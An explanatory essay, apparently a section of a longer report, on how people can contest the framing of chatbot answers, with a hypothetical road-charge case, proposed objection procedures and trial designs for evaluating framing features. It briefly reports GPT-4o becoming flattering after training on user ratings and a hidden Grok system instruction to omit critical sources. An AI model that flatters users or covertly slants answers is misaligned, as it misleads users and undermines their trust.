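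Leading chatbots let users rate an answer and usually comment on it, but users do not normally learn what happened to their comments. Ratings can also make answers worse if a company trains on them carelessly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A supporter of the road charge may give an answer a thumbs-down because it was slanted or only because it mentioned low wages.

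Settings give an individual more control. A resident could write a custom instruction telling the chatbot to end every answer about local policy by listing affected groups it has not mentioned. They could also delete memories or turn memory off. These changes affect only the answers that resident receives.

Some companies also publish rules for how their models should handle contested topics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses framing more precisely than any of the laws above. The 2025 version bars a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for balanced information on contested questions and neutral terms instead of loaded ones.

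The charity could quote these rules in its complaint, making it harder to dismiss than a general accusation of bias. But the rules guide the company's training and do not create a complaints procedure, so they don't entitle the charity to a decision, a deadline or an appeal.

Companies have occasionally consulted the public on the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025, OpenAI compared its *Model Spec* with the judgements of more than 1,000 people from several countries. It adopted some of the resulting changes and explained why it had rejected others. These exercises resemble the reasoned response a complainant would want, but the companies chose the participants, questions and timing, so a group with an objection could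 not start the process.

### Has an objection ever changed a frame?

In the clearest case, in February 2025, users got Grok to reveal a hidden system instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This was framing by omission. After users publicised the instruction, xAI removed it, and one of the company's co-founders blamed an employee who had added it without approval. The users had unusually good evidence because they could quote the instruction, whereas most slant comes from training and leaves no text to quote.

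GSA's clause shows that objections can change a public rule about slant. An agency spokesperson said the revised clause reflected its engagement with commenters, and most of the language that many of them had attacked is gone. Those commenters, who included companies, lawyers and advocacy groups, were objecting to a neutrality requirement, not to a slanted answer.

Other objections have had no visible effect. Hickok describes a coalition that warned OMB that Grok violated the government's own neutrality policy, citing examples that included conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. By March 2026, the government had not acted and was still expanding its use of Grok.

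None of the studies or company documents discussed here shows an ordinary user's complaint about emphasis leading to a lasting change in a chatbot's answers to other people. Such changes may have happened, since companies constantly revise their models and read at least some feedback, but no one can tell without a record linking complaints to changes.

### A right to a reasoned response

One proposal for addressing these gaps is a procedural right to object to a framing. The company would have to record the objection and respond with reasons, but it would not have to change the AI system's answer.

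*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban's distinction between substantive rights to contest a decision, which specify the grounds on which a complaint can succeed, and rights that establish only a process. Lawmakers can set the details of either kind, such as the deadline for a reply, in advance or leave them for companies and courts to work out later.

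A substantive right would work badly for framing because someone would have to define the correct emphasis. A process with fixed details avoids that problem. For the road charge, it could run as follows:

1. The charity names the question, the missing consideration and its evidence, such as its count of the answers that mention low wages.
2. The company publishes the objection and has a month to reply.
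3. It either describes what it will change or explains why it will change nothing. It might argue, for example, that seven in ten low-paid workers already travel by bus or train.
4. The parents and the ring-road residents can read the exchange and add objections of their own.
5. An outside body can check that the company replied on time and dealt with the consideration the charity raised.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also argues that the operator of an AI system, not the person complaining, should bear the burden of proof. A company cannot prove it chose the right frame, but it can show that it considered an omission and had a reason for it. This arrangement would suit third parties especially well, because a public reply would reach people who never saw the original answer.

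The most serious objection is that officials with any power over slant may use it to control viewpoints. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, and three other groups warned that undefined neutrality standards, combined with government-run tests, would let an administration press developers to adapt their models to its politics. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes similar worries about the final clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An administration that favoured road charges could call any mention of low wages ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the pared-back wording reduced the room for such pressure but did not eliminate it.

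A purely procedural right would reduce this danger because the outside body would not rule on the frame. But someone would still have to decide whether a reply dealt with the objection, and a hostile regulator could find fault only with the companies it disliked.

Free-speech law limits what an American regulator could require. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. It is less clear how far this protection covers a chatbot's answers, but a duty to insert the charity's paragraph would face a legal challenge.

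Even a duty to give reasons might fail in an American court. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that Florida probably could not force platforms to justify every moderation decision in detail, because the burden would discourage them from moderating at all. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024 and told the lower courts to reconsider the law. European law is more accepting of such duties and already requires platforms to give reasons when they remove posts. A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, which is why the American neutrality rules appear in contracts. If a company changed its public chatbot to suit its largest customer, those rules would affect people who had no part in the contract.

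The cost of answering objections depends on how the company handles repeated ones. If it received 100,000 objections a month and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 25,000 hours, or about 156 full-time staff. If those objections concerned only 2,000 distinct omissions and the company spent two hours on each omission, it would need 25 staff. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one public reply to each omission is more realistic than a letter to each user. For comparison, Verfassungsblog cites estimates that complying with the entire Digital Services Act costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year, though one of these estimates comes from the research arm of a technology industry association. Any fixed cost would be harder for smaller chatbot companies to bear, so a threshold based on the number of users would make sense.

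Grouping objections would also limit one form of capture, because ten thousand copies of a motoring lobby's letter would count as one objection and get one reply. But a lobby with paid researchers could still find more omissions, document them better and challenge more of the replies. A company that wanted fewer complaints might start covering whatever the best-organised groups cared about. The ring-road residents have no office and may never have heard of the 4% forecast, so they would need an ombudsman or a publicly funded group to look for omissions and object on their behalf.

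## How would we know that a feature improves judgement?

A company that accepted the objection from the drivers' charity might add a panel beneath each answer listing what the answer leaves out. The panel would probably change some residents' opinions of the road charge, but a misleading panel could do that too. To find out whether the panel helps, researchers need a standard for better judgement.

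### Five possible standards

| Standard | Test for the road charge | Assumption | Who could pass without judging well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do residents know that pollution would rise along the ring road? | The question has a known answer | Someone who knows every fact but weighs only the first one they read |
| Calibration | When residents are 70% sure of a fact, are they right about 70% of the time? | The question has a known answer, and people can report how sure they are | Someone who knows nothing and admits it |
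| Naming the frame | Can residents say that the answer was about traffic, and suggest another way to see the charge? | People who notice a frame can allow for it | Someone who repeats the panel's own list |
| Stability | Do readers of the congestion answer and the fairness answer reach similar conclusions? | The difference between the answers should not matter | Someone who never changes their mind |
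| Agreement with deliberation | Do opinions move as they would after several days of informed discussion? | The discussion was fair | Someone who absorbs the slant of the discussion's briefing materials |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to score, and the debate experiments relied on it. It can show whether residents know the city's eight findings, but not whether they weigh them well. The result also depends on when researchers test people. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) asked 961 Americans to judge disputed news claims. One group read an AI system's verdict with its sources, another worked through the evidence with the system's guidance, a third searched alone, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without the system.

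| Group | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searched alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The AI system raised people's accuracy by about 25 points while they had it, but they later judged new claims no better than the news readers did. The high score for people who searched alone is less reliable. Churina and colleagues recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who came back may have been unusually good at the task.

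Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right about 70% of the time (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). Calibration can be poor even when accuracy improves. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study of 452 people found the same pattern, this time with its own group working without AI and payments for accurate self-assessment.

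Researchers should also check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, because good calibration on average isn't enough. Someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers to doubt. Neither measure applies to whether the city should introduce the road charge, because that question has no correct answer.

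Naming the frame is closer to the notice requirement of contestability. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, proposes that organisers of public discussions ask "in what different terms might this topic be thought about?" Researchers could ask residents the same question. Residents who had just read the panel could copy its list, so a fairer test would use an answer on another subject, such as a library closure, shown without a panel. Even a good score would not show that people had resisted the frame. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants who recognised a chatbot's bias were swayed about as much as those who did not.

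Stability is a reasonable standard for equivalency framing. But the congestion and fairness answers contain different facts, so a resident who reads only one has some reason to reach a different conclusion from a resident who reads only the other. The standard is fairer when both groups have all eight findings and only the emphasis differs. Even then, a feature could remove the difference between the groups' conclusions just by making both groups ignore the ring road.

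### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

The fifth standard uses the results of Deliberative Polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. According to *Considered Opinions*, such a poll aims to show what the public would think if it had more information and thought more earnestly. In the procedure Fishkin and Luskin describe, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators, and competing experts and politicians take part in larger sessions. The organisers then survey everyone again.

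*DeliberationBench* compares the changes of opinion in these polls with those that chatbots produce. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including proposals to repeal the estate tax, build new nuclear plants and use ranked-choice voting. Six of the 12 topics were about chatbots.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

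For each proposal, the calculation produces two numbers:

> Chatbot change = average rating after the conversations − average rating before
>
> Poll change = average rating after the deliberation − average rating before

The researchers then found that proposals gaining more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). They found no such association among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. However, that group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so a real association would have been harder to detect.

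An association is weaker than agreement, as three invented proposals show:

| Proposal | Poll change | Chatbot change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot changes are smaller for proposals A and B, and proposal C gained support in the poll but lost it in the conversations. A chatbot can therefore score well on the benchmark without leaving people with the opinions they would have had after deliberating.

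The real conversations also affected disagreement differently from the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed in the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the conversations, though the widening did not differ reliably from that in the travel group. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may contradict its user less than a stranger with opposing views would.

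The researchers recommend using the benchmark for monitoring and warn against training models to score well on it. A chatbot could match the polls' results without giving people good reasons. Its results might also differ from a poll's because it gave people better information, in which case a low score would be misleading.

### Briefing materials have frames too

Whoever writes the briefing materials for a Deliberative Poll can frame the whole discussion. Barisione examined a 2007 poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% before the discussions to 42% afterwards, the largest shift in the survey.

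The briefing on pensions gave arguments for and against four approaches. But it began by presenting Europe's ageing population as a threat to the economy, and the only two facts it highlighted were about demographic change. Only the last four of its 18 arguments were about matters such as fairness to people who had worked hard, the physical demands of some jobs or the risk of poverty. The arguments on both sides were therefore mostly about what pensions cost, much like the two sides of the Gulf War debate that Entman described.

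Barisione does not claim that the frame caused the shift. Participants also learned more about European issues (their correct answers to factual questions rose from 39% to 55%), and they may have found the case for later retirement convincing. The poll cannot separate these explanations. If the frame was responsible, a chatbot that also presented pensions as a budget problem would move opinion in the same direction and score well because it shared that slant. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that the experts cannot select the briefing information from a neutral position.

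*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) provides some evidence against a general political bias in Deliberative Polls. It analysed 65 survey statements on which participants had significantly changed their views. The changes had almost no correlation with whether a statement was liberal or conservative (0.02). Participants moved slightly towards cosmopolitan positions (0.21), which treat issues as crossing national borders. The evidence for a shift towards egalitarian and collectivist positions was weaker. The sample was too small to rule out modest biases. The overall correlation also cannot show that any particular briefing was fair, because opposite slants in different polls would cancel out.

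Group discussion can add distortions unrelated to the briefing. *Deliberative Distortions?* lists three possibilities: members may converge on one view, become more extreme, or move towards the views of richer, better-educated or male participants.

Organisers could test for framing by varying the briefing. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes a trial that examined which parts of Deliberative Polling changed attitudes on two local issues, one of them an airport expansion. A city consulting on its road charge could similarly give half the participants a briefing that opened with traffic and half one that opened with wages, and keep the two groups apart. If both groups reached similar opinions, the result would be a more credible standard for judging a chatbot. Barisione also recommends involving groups with different frames in writing the materials, which here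 would include the charity, the parents and the ring-road residents.

### A trial for the road charge

A trial of the panel could randomly assign people to three groups:

1. The first group reads the congestion answer alone.
2. The second reads the congestion answer with the panel, which lists the main findings it omits.
3. The third reads the fairness answer alone.

Participants would then rate the charge from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). The difference in ratings between the first and third groups would measure the effect of the frame, and the difference between the first and second the effect of the panel. Participants would also answer factual questions, state their confidence and name a consideration that the AI's answer had left out.

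The researchers should not treat user satisfaction as a sixth standard. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated conversations with GPT-5 well below those with the other models, although the models' effects on opinion did not differ reliably. In the study by Churina and colleagues, people gave their lowest ratings to the session in which the group that searched alone judged new claims most accurately.

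The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison between two groups, the standard approximation uses Cohen's *d*:

> People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect an effect of the chosen size four times out of five.

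Shu and colleagues found a *d* of 0.14 between readers of GPT-4o's default summaries and readers of Wikipedia. To detect a framing effect of that size, the trial needs 15.7 ÷ 0.14², or about 800 people per group. If the panel halved the effect, the difference between the first two groups would be 0.07. Detecting that takes four times as many people, which is 15.7 ÷ 0.07², or about 3,200 per group and 9,600 in all.

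Opposing frames could have a larger effect. The liberal and conservative summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment left readers roughly 0.4 standard deviations apart. With that gap, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect the frame's effect, and about 390 would be enough to detect that a panel had halved it. But those readers were learning about unfamiliar historical events, whereas many residents already know whether they would have to pay the charge, so a cautious researcher would plan for the smaller effect.

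Asking people for their opinions before they read anything can reduce the required sample size. If opinions before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first rating cuts the sample roughly in half. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

With only three groups, a slanted panel could also look like a good one. A panel that listed only objections to the charge would move readers of the congestion answer towards the fairness group, and so would appear to correct the frame. A fourth group, which read the fairness answer with a matching panel, would reveal the slant, because a good panel should narrow the gap between readers of the two answers, while a slanted one would push both groups the same way. But comparing two gaps is less precise than comparing two averages. If the original gap were 0.14, detecting a panel that halved it would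 take about 6,400 people in each of the four groups.

### What a study of a hundred people can find

Many of the experiments on features for contesting frames are far smaller than this. Song and colleagues' comparison of three chatbots had 83 participants, and the AI-Voyager study had 24. If researchers tested the panel with 50 people in each group and the true difference was 0.07, they would have about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant result. That chance would be 5% if the panel did nothing.

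A significant result would also be misleading. With 50 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, which is more than five times the true effect. About one in six significant results would point in the wrong direction. We would learn just as little from a non-significant result, because the study would probably have missed the effect.

Small studies can show that people misunderstand a button or find a panel tiring, and they can detect large effects. But with 50 people per group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. The openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week experiment shifted attitudes by only 0.36, so a study of a hundred people cannot settle whether a panel reduces an ordinary framing effect.

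### When people have to open the feature

The trial so far shows the panel to everyone. If the company hid it behind a button, researchers would have to ask both whether the panel helps people who read it and whether offering the button helps users as a whole.

Comparing people who press the button with people who don't would answer neither question, because those who press it may already be more curious or more doubtful about the charge. To measure the effect of the offer, researchers should randomly assign who sees the button and compare everyone in the two groups, including those who saw the button but didn't press it.

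If one in five people opened the panel and it moved each of them by 0.07, the average difference between the groups would be 0.014, and the trial would need about 80,000 people per group. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a chatbot company could run one on its own users.

People who open a feature may also respond to it differently from those who don't. *Persuading the Enemy* addressed the same problem with partisan news by combining free choice with assigned exposure. In one of its experiments, described in Technology Networks' *Can the News Really Shape Your Views?*, some participants could choose between Fox News, MSNBC and the Food Network, while others had to view the one they were assigned. Those who preferred the Food Network but had to view political news were influenced more than those who chose political news.

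If the panel works the same way, an assigned trial would overstate the effect of offering it through a button. Suppose the panel had an effect of 0.03 on the one in five people who would open it, and 0.08 on everyone else. An assigned trial would find an average effect of 0.07. The button would reach only the first group, so its effect across all users would be 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, less than half the 0.014 calculated above. Researchers could detect this difference by asking everyone in the assigned trial beforehand whether they wanted to see the panel.

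### After the first day

People may press a new button just because it is new. A one-session trial cannot separate this curiosity from a lasting habit, so researchers should let participants use the feature for several weeks, on several topics, and record how often they press the button. If half of them pressed it in the first week and 5% in the sixth, the later figure would be the better guide to ordinary use.

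Researchers should also ask for opinions again after a delay, with the length depending on the feature's purpose. For a resident who consults a chatbot the evening before the vote, an effect that lasts one day is enough. A feature meant to make people better at spotting omissions has to improve their results on a later test, on a new subject and without the panel. In a similar test by Churina and colleagues, the AI-assisted groups did no better than the news readers.

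A delayed test needs more recruits because some people will not return. If 30% dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 4,600 people per group to finish with 3,200. Extra recruits would not help if the panel affected who stayed. For example, supporters of the charge might leave because the panel's list of objections irritated them, and the remaining readers would then seem to have turned against the charge even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers should compare the first-day opinions of people who returned with those of people who did not, separately for each group.
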